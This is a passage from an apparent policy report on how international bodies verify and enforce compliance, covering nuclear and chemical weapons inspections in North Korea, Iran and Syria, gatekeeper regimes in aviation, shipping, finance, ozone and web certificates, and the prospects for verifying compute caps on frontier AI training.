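For the next year, inspectors could do little more than maintain their cameras and seals. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor so hastily that the agency could no longer work out the fuel's history, which would have shown whether the country had removed plutonium in earlier years. The Board cut off technical assistance except for medical projects, and three days later North Korea left the agency.

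Former US president Jimmy Carter visited North Korea that month and helped calm the crisis. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for a promise of modern power reactors and shipments of heavy fuel oil. IAEA inspectors lived at the site and monitored the freeze for eight years. They never got the access they needed to check North Korea's original declaration, despite 17 rounds of technical talks.

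The arrangement collapsed after the United States said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The oil shipments stopped. In December North Korea cut the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave. RFE/RL (2003) reported that it threatened war in response to talk of UN sanctions. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT and claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already given 89 days' notice in 1993.

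The Board referred the matter to the Security Council again in February, but the Council imposed no sanctions until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. It tightened them after a second test in 2009. The International Peace Institute (2010) observes that North Korea was the first party to announce its withdrawal from the NPT and that this raised doubts about whether the treaty's exit rules were adequate. A state could use the treaty to acquire reactors and expertise, then withdraw when inspections became inconvenient.

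The UN Security Council adopted much harsher sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017, when China and Russia were willing to support them, but North Korea kept its weapons. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that tracked violations. The sanctions stayed in force, but governments lost their main shared source of information about who was breaking them.

### Iran and the veto in reverse

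Iran's case began in 2002, when an opposition group revealed nuclear sites that the government had not declared. Inspectors documented years of unreported work, but the IAEA Board waited until September 2005 to find Iran in noncompliance, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. The Board's resolution described "many failures and breaches", according to the Arms Control Association. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council the following February.

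Between 2006 and 2010, the Council passed six resolutions ordering Iran to stop enriching uranium, four of which imposed sanctions. Iran kept enriching, but in July 2015, after American and European restrictions on its oil sales and banks added to the pressure, it agreed to limit enrichment and accept closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. That December the agency delivered its final assessment of Iran's possible past weapons work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019).

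The negotiators of the Iran nuclear deal expected that Russia or China might one day veto new sanctions on Iran, so they reversed the effect of the veto. Under a procedure that became known as "snapback", if a participant in the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution.

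The United States left the deal in 2018, although inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits. Iran began exceeding them the next year and later reduced inspectors' access. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the second time, because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Eleven members abstained and two did not vote, the Saudi Gazette reported. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States later joined in.

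Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August 2025. Only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the old resolutions took effect again in late September. According to a UK government statement to the Board (2025), they again require Iran to suspend all enrichment. Russia and China say that the procedure was invalid and that they are not bound by the result. Snapback prevented them from blocking the formal return of the sanctions, but it can't make them stop trading with Iran.

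The IAEA Board reported its 2025 finding on Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost 15 months after making it. The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight abstentions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, judged concrete action by the Council unlikely because Russia and China have vetoes. The resolution also endorsed a diplomatic settlement, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

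By then the larger problem was access. Inspectors had returned to some undamaged sites by November 2025, according to Qazinform's *IAEA reports progress as inspectors resume work in Iran*, but a second war began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* cites an agency report of 13 November 2026, which said that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September and no other facility since. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met.

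The agency estimates that before the attacks of June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. It believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but cannot check. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. Governments therefore have to guess, and some may assume the worst.

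### Syria and the search for who was responsible

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia, Syria's main ally, then helped arrange a deal in which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its stockpile. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the deal that September. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014, during its civil war.

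Syria had not declared its entire chemical weapons programme, and chemical attacks continued. At first the OPCW's investigators could establish whether a chemical weapon had been used but could not name the attacker, so Syria and Russia could accept that an attack had happened and blame the rebels. The investigators also did not gather the evidence needed to prove a war crime (International Peace Institute, 2017).

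In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and the Islamic State group for two mustard gas attacks. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks. Russia rejected the findings against its ally and vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, which expired in November 2017.

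Other governments moved the work to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. In June 2018 the Conference voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its new team found reasonable grounds in April 2020 to believe that Syria's air force had carried out three chemical attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the Executive Council voted, with 29 votes in favour and 28 needed, to give Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and the sites involved.

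After Syria missed the deadline, the Conference voted on 21 April 2021, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, to suspend its rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the organisation. No party had lost these rights before. The penalty embarrassed the government but did not deprive it of money, weapons or Russian support. The elimination of Syria's chemical weapons programme was still on the Council's agenda in July 2024 (OPCW, 2024). Real cooperation began only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad that December and the new authorities invited inspectors to look for what he had hidden.

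### What the findings achieved

Inspectors detected the problem with North Korea's plutonium 14 years before its first nuclear test, early enough for governments to try diplomacy. The eight-year freeze probably kept North Korea's plutonium stock much smaller than it would otherwise have been, but governments could not agree on a response that would stop the programme.

Verification also gave rival governments some facts in common. Diplomats who disagree about what to do with Iran can still start from the same estimate of its uranium stock, though the estimate becomes less useful every month that inspectors stay away. Governments found it harder to agree on the facts in Syria. Russia never accepted that its ally was responsible, and 34 countries abstained even after a detailed technical report. The report did help persuade 87 others, and it remains as a record for any future trial.

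The third benefit was legal, in that the agency's reports made it much easier for the Security Council to justify its sanctions on Iran in 2006. Once the Council has imposed sanctions, a bank or shipping company in a country with no stake in the dispute has to comply, provided its government enforces them. Governments can also act on a finding without the Council, as the European Union did when it imposed its own sanctions on Syrian officials and scientists over chemical weapons.

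None of this compelled a determined government to give up a weapon it regarded as essential. North Korea accepted poverty and isolation, and Assad relied on Russia. Findings had the most effect when combined with a serious threat or an attractive offer. Syria gave up most of its chemical weapons under threat of air strikes, and Iran accepted limits to regain access to its oil markets.

A clean report does not guarantee good treatment either. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran while Iran was still keeping to the nuclear limits it had agreed to. A government that expects punishment regardless of what inspectors report has less reason to let them in.

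### Why do states comply?

Political scientists have long disagreed about how much punishment matters. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states generally keep their promises. Governments negotiate treaties to suit their interests and do not have to sign them. Officials usually follow an established rule because reconsidering it in every case would take time and political effort. They also feel some obligation to obey the law, which would explain why they argue so carefully over treaty wording.

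Chayes and Chayes argue that states often fall short of their treaty obligations without cheating. The treaty may be ambiguous, the government may lack the money or staff to carry it out, or circumstances may have changed faster than it could adapt. Their remedy is to clarify the rule, offer technical and financial help, and make each state's conduct more visible to the others. They regard sanctions as expensive, difficult to organise and of doubtful effect. They accept that some states violate treaties deliberately, but think this is the less common problem. They also admit that nobody can measure compliance in general. For example, there is no obvious way to score Iraq's compliance, since it respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia while invading Iran and Kuwait.

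*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) accepts that compliance with treaties is usually high but doubts that we can learn much from this. Governments may comply with most treaties because they avoid signing difficult ones. The paper compares them to a school orchestra that has stopped rehearsing but still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

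In one model, two countries each start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to reduce them. Each country would gain in the short term by secretly keeping its own tariffs high while the other cut them. The deterrent is that the other country will suspend the agreement for a time if it discovers the breach. For a cut of 5 per cent, a suspension of two periods is long enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the agreement, so the suspension has to last longer. With the numbers used in the model, even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

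The result depends on those numbers, but the general principle is that a violator must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained from the violation. The punishment need not equal the harm to the victim. Other states can impose it without an international court, for instance by withdrawing trade benefits.

Some of the historical evidence that Downs and colleagues cite fits their theory well. Complying with the 1979 SALT II agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union would have been easy, because it still allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. When governments wanted deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made the WTO's penalties more automatic. The treaties that cut missiles and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War fit the theory less well, since they were deep and had little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues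 reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much that it might have disarmed anyway. This is plausible, but explaining away the main exceptions makes the theory difficult to test.

The managerial view of Chayes and Chayes describes the everyday work of safeguards well. A small country that submits its accounts late or still has an outdated agreement probably needs training and a reminder, and sanctions would be absurd. But most NPT members had no plans to build a bomb, so the low number of formal violations does not show that punishment is unnecessary. South Korea and Taiwan did have such plans, and they stopped their early programmes under heavy American pressure, which is enforcement even though no treaty body ordered it.

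North Korea, Iran and Syria give more support to Downs and colleagues. North Korea understood what a special inspection was and could easily have afforded to let inspectors into two buildings. Unclear wording in the convention does not explain Syria's use of sarin. These governments valued what they were hiding more than they feared the likely punishment. But North Korea also shows the limits of enforcement, because no punishment that China would support was large enough to make it comply. Bargaining achieved more there for a while, which suggests that rewards can partly replace penalties.

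The distinction applies to rules for frontier AI too. A developer that already keeps good records could adopt a common format for incident reports with little change, so clear definitions and technical help may be enough to get most developers to use it. A cap on training compute is a deep commitment because a government could gain a lead by cheating secretly, and the threat of losing its vote in an international body would hardly deter a government that wanted that lead. The other parties would need a penalty, or a reward they could withdraw, that outweighed the lead. They would also have to agree on that response before anyone broke the rule, as the negotiators did with snapback, because afterwards the violator's allies would have a reason to object.

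## Which international bodies give technical standards real force?

An organisation that cannot punish anyone can still get its standards followed if a gatekeeper turns away those who break them. An airline needs permission to land, a ship needs access to ports, a bank needs other banks to accept its payments, and a website needs browsers to trust it. International bodies in aviation, shipping, finance, ozone protection and internet security all depend on such gatekeepers. Usually an expert body publishes a judgement, such as a safety rating or a place on a list, and the gatekeepers use it to decide whom to admit. The gatekeepers can act without a vote in the UN Security Council, so no permanent member can veto their decisions.

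### Aviation and permission to land

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, writes the safety standards for international flights. Its Council adopts them as annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that created the organisation. Under Article 90, an annex needs a two-thirds vote in the Council and then takes effect, normally within three months, unless a majority of member states register disapproval. No government has to ratify it, so ICAO can update its rules much more easily than the parties to most treaties can.

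A state can still legally decline to follow a standard, but it must do so openly. Article 38 requires a government that finds a standard impracticable to notify ICAO of how its own practice differs, immediately or, for an amended standard, within 60 days. ICAO then informs the other members. Under Article 33, other countries must recognise an aircraft's airworthiness certificate and its crew's licences if the country that issued them applies requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. If its requirements are lower, they may refuse. This gives states a reason to comply, because an airline whose certificates and licences no other country accepts cannot fly abroad.

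Governments have often reported their differences from ICAO standards late or not at all, so since 1999 ICAO has also audited members' aviation regulators under agreements with each government. The auditors calculate a score after examining eight parts of the oversight system, including the law, the supply of qualified inspectors and the regulator's response to problems it finds. If a regulator lets an airline fly without meeting the minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern" and publish it. But ICAO cannot ground an airline, and only governments can keep aircraft out of their airspace.

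The most influential of these gatekeepers are the United States and the European Union. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators against ICAO standards. If it places a country in Category 2, that country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States or sign new code-sharing deals with American carriers. The EU has kept a list of banned airlines since 2006. It can ban a single carrier or every carrier a country certifies, so a well-run airline can keep flying even if its home regulator is weak.

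Thailand shows how these decisions interact. In early 2015 ICAO auditors found that its regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and ICAO published a significant safety concern in June. In December the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 from the Category 1 rating it had held since 1997, according to the aviation research firm CAPA (2025). The FAA cited a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods, according to *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (Shepardson, 2025). The EU considered the same weaknesses but banned no Thai airline.

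Thailand set up a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), and re-examined its airlines' certificates. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's Category 1 rating until 22 April 2025, seven and a half years later. CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025) describes a reassessment that began in November 2024 and identified 36 problems. CAAT revised its regulations, and the FAA made its final visit in March 2025.

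The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025) dates the 36 problems to the original downgrade instead. CAAT is more likely to be right, since it had to fix them. If it is, American inspectors found the 36 problems in a system that ICAO had cleared seven years earlier. The two results are compatible, because ICAO was concerned with an urgent risk, while the FAA judged the whole system.

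The downgrade probably had little effect on Thai airlines in the American market. Thai Airways had dropped its Los Angeles route a few weeks before, and no airline was flying between the two countries when the rating was restored, according to ch-aviation (2025). But The Pattaya News notes that other countries, such as South Korea, align their decisions with the American rating. A poor rating in one large market can therefore make it harder for airlines to enter several others.

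The FAA does not rate itself, but ICAO audits the United States like any other member. Foreign regulators can also stop relying on the FAA's judgement. The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX as safe, but after a second one crashed in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the model before the FAA did.

### Shipping and detention in port

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, oversees the main conventions on ship safety and pollution. The country where a ship is registered, called the flag state, must inspect it and issue its certificates. But owners can choose where to register, and registries earn fees from the ships they attract. Many flag states leave the inspections to private classification societies, which the shipowner pays. Registries and classification societies therefore have much the same conflict of interest as a certifier that wants to keep its client.

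Ports provide a second check through port state control, which Paris MoU (2026) describes as a way to enforce the rules when both the owner and the flag state have failed. Fourteen European countries began coordinating their inspections in 1982 under a voluntary agreement, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU), and eight other regional arrangements now exist. Inspectors get their power to hold a ship from the international conventions and the port country's own law, so the agreement itself does not have to be a treaty.

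An inspector who boards a ship first checks its certificates and general condition, and looks further if something seems wrong. For a minor fault, the inspector sets a deadline. If the ship cannot sail without endangering the people on board or threatening unreasonable harm to the sea, the inspector detains it until the crew or a repair yard has fixed the problem. The owner loses income during the detention. A ship that fails repeatedly can lose access to every port in the region. An inspector can detect a violation, rule on it and impose the first penalty in one afternoon, without the agreement of an international committee.

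Ports use this power unevenly, as the 2025 regional figures below show. The figures come from Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025* and Abuja MoU's *Report of Annual Port State Inspection Data (APSID 2025)*.

| Agreement | Inspections | Share that found faults | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
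| Paris (Europe and Canada) | 16,474 | 60% | 688 | 4.18% |
| Tokyo (Asia-Pacific) | 35,546 | 65% | 1,255 | 3.53% |
| Abuja (mainly West and Central Africa) | 3,948 | 8% | 24 | 0.6% |

Inspectors in Europe and Asia concentrate on ships that seem risky, so these rates overstate how much of the world's fleet is unsafe. Both rates are higher than just before the pandemic. Better ships can't easily explain the African figures. Ghana recorded faults in 129 of 288 inspections, while neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire listed none in 468. Some authorities probably inspect superficially or do not report what they find.

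The Paris MoU also uses its results to rank flags, which gives governments a reason to supervise their own ships. It takes all the inspections of a flag's ships over three years and compares the number of detentions with a benchmark of 7 per cent. Because a flag with few inspections could do badly by chance, it allows a margin. For *n* inspections, a flag goes on the black list if its detentions exceed this limit:

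0.07*n* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × *n*)

Cameroon's ships had 44 detentions in 138 inspections between 2023 and 2025. The benchmark implies about 10 detentions for that many inspections, and the formula sets the limit at 15. This record put Cameroon last of the 69 flags on the lists. Norway's ships had 23 detentions in 1,742 inspections, and could have had 104 with Norway still on the white list. A ship's flag affects its risk rating, and high-risk ships are inspected about every six months, while the safest are inspected every two to three years. An owner considering a cheap registry therefore has to allow for inspection delays.

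The Tokyo MOU, whose 22 members include China, Japan and Australia, has begun to rank shipping companies as well. After a trial in 2025, it decided to publish lists of the best and worst performers every quarter from January 2026. A company's own record is harder to escape than a ship's flag, which the company can change quickly.

Port inspectors cannot check ships that stay out of port. The Paris MoU's report warns of substandard ships that pass along its members' coasts without stopping. Many ships in the "shadow fleet" that carries sanctioned oil can avoid Western ports. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that a growing number of ships also sail with fraudulent registrations and certificates, and that the Paris MoU's members are preparing common guidance on handling them.

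Political conflict has weakened the network too. The Paris MoU suspended Russia in May 2022, but Russia remains a full member of the Tokyo MOU, which keeps its inspection database in Moscow. The link between that database and the Paris MoU's is suspended, so inspectors in one region can less easily look up a ship's record in the other.

### Finance and the grey list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 countries created it in 1989 without a treaty, and it has no legal power over any bank. Its main source of evidence is peer review. According to *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), about five experts from other countries study a country's laws and records, then spend roughly ten working days there. At least 27 weeks later, a plenary meeting discusses their report. The country can dispute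 its ratings, but the plenary decides the final wording.

If the FATF finds serious weaknesses, it can put the country on one of two public lists, which it updates in February, June and October. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring, and it imposes no formal restrictions. The black list is for countries that have made too little progress or do not cooperate, and the FATF calls on governments to take extra precautions against them.

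Banks impose the penalty when the FATF lists a country. A bank that handles criminal money risks heavy fines from its own regulator, so it has to check customers from risky countries more carefully, which costs money. If a country brings in little business, dropping its banks, known as de-risking, may be cheaper than checking their payments. Lagarda and Verastegui write that many banks classify countries by risk with automated systems, which are updated when the FATF publishes its lists. A new listing can therefore slow a country's payments even if no government has ordered the banks to act.

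Economists disagree about how much grey-listing costs a country. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund, uses quarterly data on emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Its main estimate covers 81 countries, 28 of which had been on the grey list. Because a country with weak financial controls may have other problems that put investors off, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables, built from measures such as credit ratings, exchange rates and American interest rates.

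Kida and Paetzold had too many variables to sensibly include in one regression, so they selected among them using lasso, which minimises prediction errors plus a penalty for the size of each coefficient. The penalty forces the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero, leaving only the variables that clearly improve the predictions. They ran lasso once to find which variables predicted capital inflows and again to find which predicted grey-listing. They then estimated the effect of grey-listing on inflows in an ordinary regression, controlling for every variable selected in either round. The second round matters because leaving out a variable closely tied to grey-listing can distort the estimate, even if that variable predicts inflows only weakly.

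They found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4.6 to 10.5. A country that produces $100 billion a year would therefore lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter. Direct investment, share and bond purchases, and other flows such as bank loans all fell by similar amounts.

This estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Only about 0.7 per cent of the observations involved grey-listing. The result also depends on how many quarters around the announcement are counted. The fall is 4.8 per cent with one quarter on either side and 8.2 per cent with four. A wider window includes investors who reacted early or late, but it can also include unrelated problems. Even a very long list of controls may not separate the effect of the listing from the effect of the bad news that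 led to it. Several earlier studies found small effects or none.

Newer work supports a smaller figure. Lagarda and Verastegui's paper for the Inter-American Development Bank applied similar methods to data on 86 countries and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also looked for a sudden break when a country was listed, which slower economic changes would not easily produce, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. The second estimate is probably a better guide to the effect of the list itself. It is still a substantial penalty from an organisation with no legal powers.

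After a country left the list, its inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost. Banks need time and money to rebuild relationships they have closed, so the penalty can outlast the violation. The effect was strongest in emerging and developing economies. Neither study shows that grey-listing reduces money laundering, and some payments may move to informal channels that are harder to monitor.

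Critics argue that the system is unfair because the countries with the fewest banking links have the most to fear from losing them. Banks could hardly stop dealing with the United States, even after a bad review. In 2016 FATF reviewers rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but it stayed off the grey list. The FATF has listed some rich places, including the United Arab Emirates in 2022 and Monaco in 2024, and in 2024 it changed its criteria to put less pressure on the poorest countries. These steps answer part of the criticism, but banks will still find it easier to leave a small market than a large one.

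### A trade ban and a fund to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and insulating foam. Its negotiators worried that production would move to countries that refused to join. Article 4 therefore bans parties from trading in the controlled chemicals with non-parties, except those that can show they follow the rules. As more countries joined, the market left to outsiders shrank, which gave them a stronger reason to join, and every UN member is now a party.

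Poorer countries also needed help to give up cheap chemicals. The protocol gave them about ten extra years to meet most of the early deadlines, and a fund financed by richer countries pays the agreed extra costs of switching. When a country misses a target, a committee of ten parties first asks for an explanation and usually recommends a plan and further assistance. If that fails, the parties can issue a caution or suspend the country's rights under the protocol. This is close to the managerial approach that Chayes and Chayes favour, although the possible loss of trade makes it more coercive.

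The protocol is also unusually easy to update. Parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers, as long as majorities of both richer and poorer countries agree. The decision then binds all parties, including those that voted against it.

Factories should have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used in foam, by 2010. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. This implied extra emissions of roughly 13,000 tonnes a year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached foam companies in China, and 18 of them confirmed that they used CFC-11. In 2019 another team used readings from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, together with models of the wind, to trace at least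 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China.

The Chinese government inspected foam factories, destroyed illegal production equipment and prosecuted some of those responsible. By 2019 global emissions had fallen by about a quarter from their recent average and were back near their pre-2012 level. The parties never formally found China in violation, and no country stopped trading with it. China's government enforced the rules itself, probably because it had little to gain from protecting small illegal producers once the evidence was public. It might have responded differently if the emissions had come from an industry it considered vital.

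CFC-11 mixes into the air and lasts for decades, so scientists could detect the violation without entering a factory. They could locate it only because monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Much of the world is out of range of such stations, which is one reason nobody has fully explained the rest of the increase.

### Browsers and website certificates

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs proof that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The site presents a digital certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that has checked who controls the site's address. Browser makers such as Google, Apple and Mozilla, the developer of Firefox, keep lists of the authorities they trust. If a site's certificate comes from anyone else, visitors see a warning that the connection may be unsafe, so hardly any website owner would pay for such a certificate.

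Browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules in a voluntary association, the CA/Browser Forum. The rules cover how an authority must check a site, what a certificate must contain and how quickly the authority must cancel a faulty one, generally within 24 hours or five days. Authorities pay outside auditors to examine them every year, but browser makers have other ways to find violations. Since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has required new certificates to appear in public logs, which researchers and competitors can search for certificates that break the rules. Cryptography makes it difficult to alter or delete a log entry unnoticed. Mozilla also hosts a public site where authorities have to explain their mistakes.

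In 2024 this process ended the certificate business of Entrust, an American company whose customers included banks and governments. That March, Entrust disclosed that about 26,000 of its certificates lacked a required link to a policy document. The missing link did not help criminals attack anyone, but Entrust was slow to stop issuing the faulty certificates and then delayed cancelling many of them, arguing that cancellation would disrupt its customers. In May, Mozilla listed a series of failures by Entrust and asked for a plan to prevent more.

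Google was not satisfied with the response. In June it announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates later that year, citing several years of compliance failures and unkept promises. Mozilla and Apple followed. In early 2025 Entrust sold its certificate business to Sectigo, a competitor.

The penalty was arguably severe for a missing link, but the case against Entrust was that a company unwilling to follow a simple rule on time might also delay when a certificate was dangerous. Browser makers limited the harm to others by letting existing certificates work until they expired, which gave website owners months to find a new supplier. Google and Mozilla had used a similar gradual approach against Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, in 2017 and 2018. Browser makers can therefore punish even a large authority, provided its customers can go elsewhere.

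No government took part in the decision against Entrust. That made the decision fast but left a great deal of power with Google, whose browser has around two-thirds of the market. Google issues certificates itself, so it can remove its own competitors, and they can't appeal to an independent court within the system. Public logs and open discussion make an unjustified removal easier to criticise, but they can't reverse it.

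Governments have started to resist browser makers' control over which website certificates to trust. A 2024 EU law requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from authorities that European governments supervise. Browser makers and security researchers warned that this could make it harder to remove a careless authority. Supporters wanted Europe to depend less on a few American companies to decide whom its citizens can trust online. Both concerns are legitimate, because the independence that lets browser makers remove a careless authority also lets them override governments.

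### When gatekeepers work, and whom they miss

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes ICAO, the IMO and the FATF as models for a system that certifies countries and makes access to markets depend on the certificate. The other two regimes fit this model loosely, although browser makers judge companies, not countries, and the Montreal Protocol controls trade in only a small group of chemicals.

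| Field | Who makes the finding | Gatekeeper | What a violator can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO, the FAA or the EU | Governments that control airspace | New routes or all access |
| Shipping | Port inspectors | Port states | Sailing time, then access to ports |
| Finance | FATF members | Banks | Foreign investment and payments |
| Ozone | Parties to the protocol | Trading partners and the fund | Trade in controlled chemicals, or aid |
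| Internet security | Browser makers | Browser makers | Nearly all its customers |

Enforcement is more reliable when gatekeepers themselves benefit from refusing violators, as these mostly do. A government that turns away an unsafe airline protects its own passengers, and a bank that turns down a risky customer may avoid a fine. Enforcing UN sanctions on North Korea is much harder for China, which has to give up trade and accept instability on its border.

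A treaty can require the gatekeeper to act when self-interest is not enough. The Montreal Protocol, for example, bans its parties from trading in controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Trager and colleagues propose a similar condition for AI: to obtain a certificate, a country would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. They argue that this reverses the usual collective action problem, because countries would have to coordinate to avoid enforcing the rules. The argument is persuasive for small and medium-sized countries, but a very large one could still break the rule and challenge the others to exclude it.

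The penalties are also easier to impose because they can start small and end once the problem is fixed. A ship can leave once it is repaired, and Thailand kept flying to most of the world while it rebuilt its regulator. Gatekeepers would hesitate more if every finding meant permanent exclusion. Penalties imposed by private firms are harder to end, as the slow recovery of grey-listed countries shows. The FATF can remove a country from its list but cannot order banks to return.

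Specific rules make decisions easier to defend. Anyone can see whether a fire door closes or a certificate lacks a required field. FATF reviewers have to judge whether a country's whole system for catching money launderers works, which leaves more room for political influence and for suspicion of it. Specific rules still do not guarantee equal treatment, as the difference between Ghana's inspections and Côte d'Ivoire's suggests.

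All these systems have most force against those who need access and can't easily replace it. This favours large economies, which other countries usually depend on too much to exclude and whose own regulators often act as the gatekeepers. Exclusion also gives those shut out a reason to build alternatives. A single ship that avoids European ports may find it hard to do business, but hundreds of them can support their own traders, insurers and registries willing to accept them. Demand for such alternatives grows as gatekeepers use their power more often for purposes that others reject.

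## Can compliance with frontier AI rules be verified?

A port can detain a ship because an inspector can see that its fire door does not close. The evidence of compliance with most frontier AI rules, however, is on the developer's computers, which outsiders need permission to examine. Outsiders can still check some things fairly well, such as whether a very large data centre exists or whether a developer evaluated a model before releasing it. But they cannot yet measure how much training a data centre has done without relying on the developer's figures, and there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is.

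Existing laws mostly rely on developers to report accurately. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and a US executive order required reports above a compute threshold until January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that both relied on self-reported figures and that neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical way to check them.

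*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divides verification into four questions. Did the declared computers do the work their owner claims? Does the resulting model meet the rules? Did the same computers also do undeclared work? Does anyone have a hidden data centre? A state that wants to cheat will cheat where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so good answers to any three of these questions are of limited use if the remaining one can't be answered well.

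### A training run in numbers

Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10²⁶ operations, and a developer has 100,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the cap in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 10 MW. A cluster of 100,000 similar chips would therefore need about 100 MW, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. The electricity turns into heat, and the cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. A developer could use 10,000 chips instead, but the same training run would take about 290 days.

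The table shows how many chips a developer would need to reach different caps in 29 days. The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what outsiders can find.

| Cap on one run | Chips needed | Approximate power | Could outsiders find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,000,000 | 1,000 MW | Almost certainly |
| 10²⁶ operations | 100,000 | 100 MW | Very probably, though a determined state might hide it |
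| 10²⁵ operations | 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly, if nobody tries to hide it |
| 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not |

Smaller AI computing sites are harder to detect. A site with 10,000 chips usually has large water-cooled chillers or cooling towers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one test of satellite images, a classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Electricity records can also point to a site, but a steady load of 10 MW might belong to a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill.

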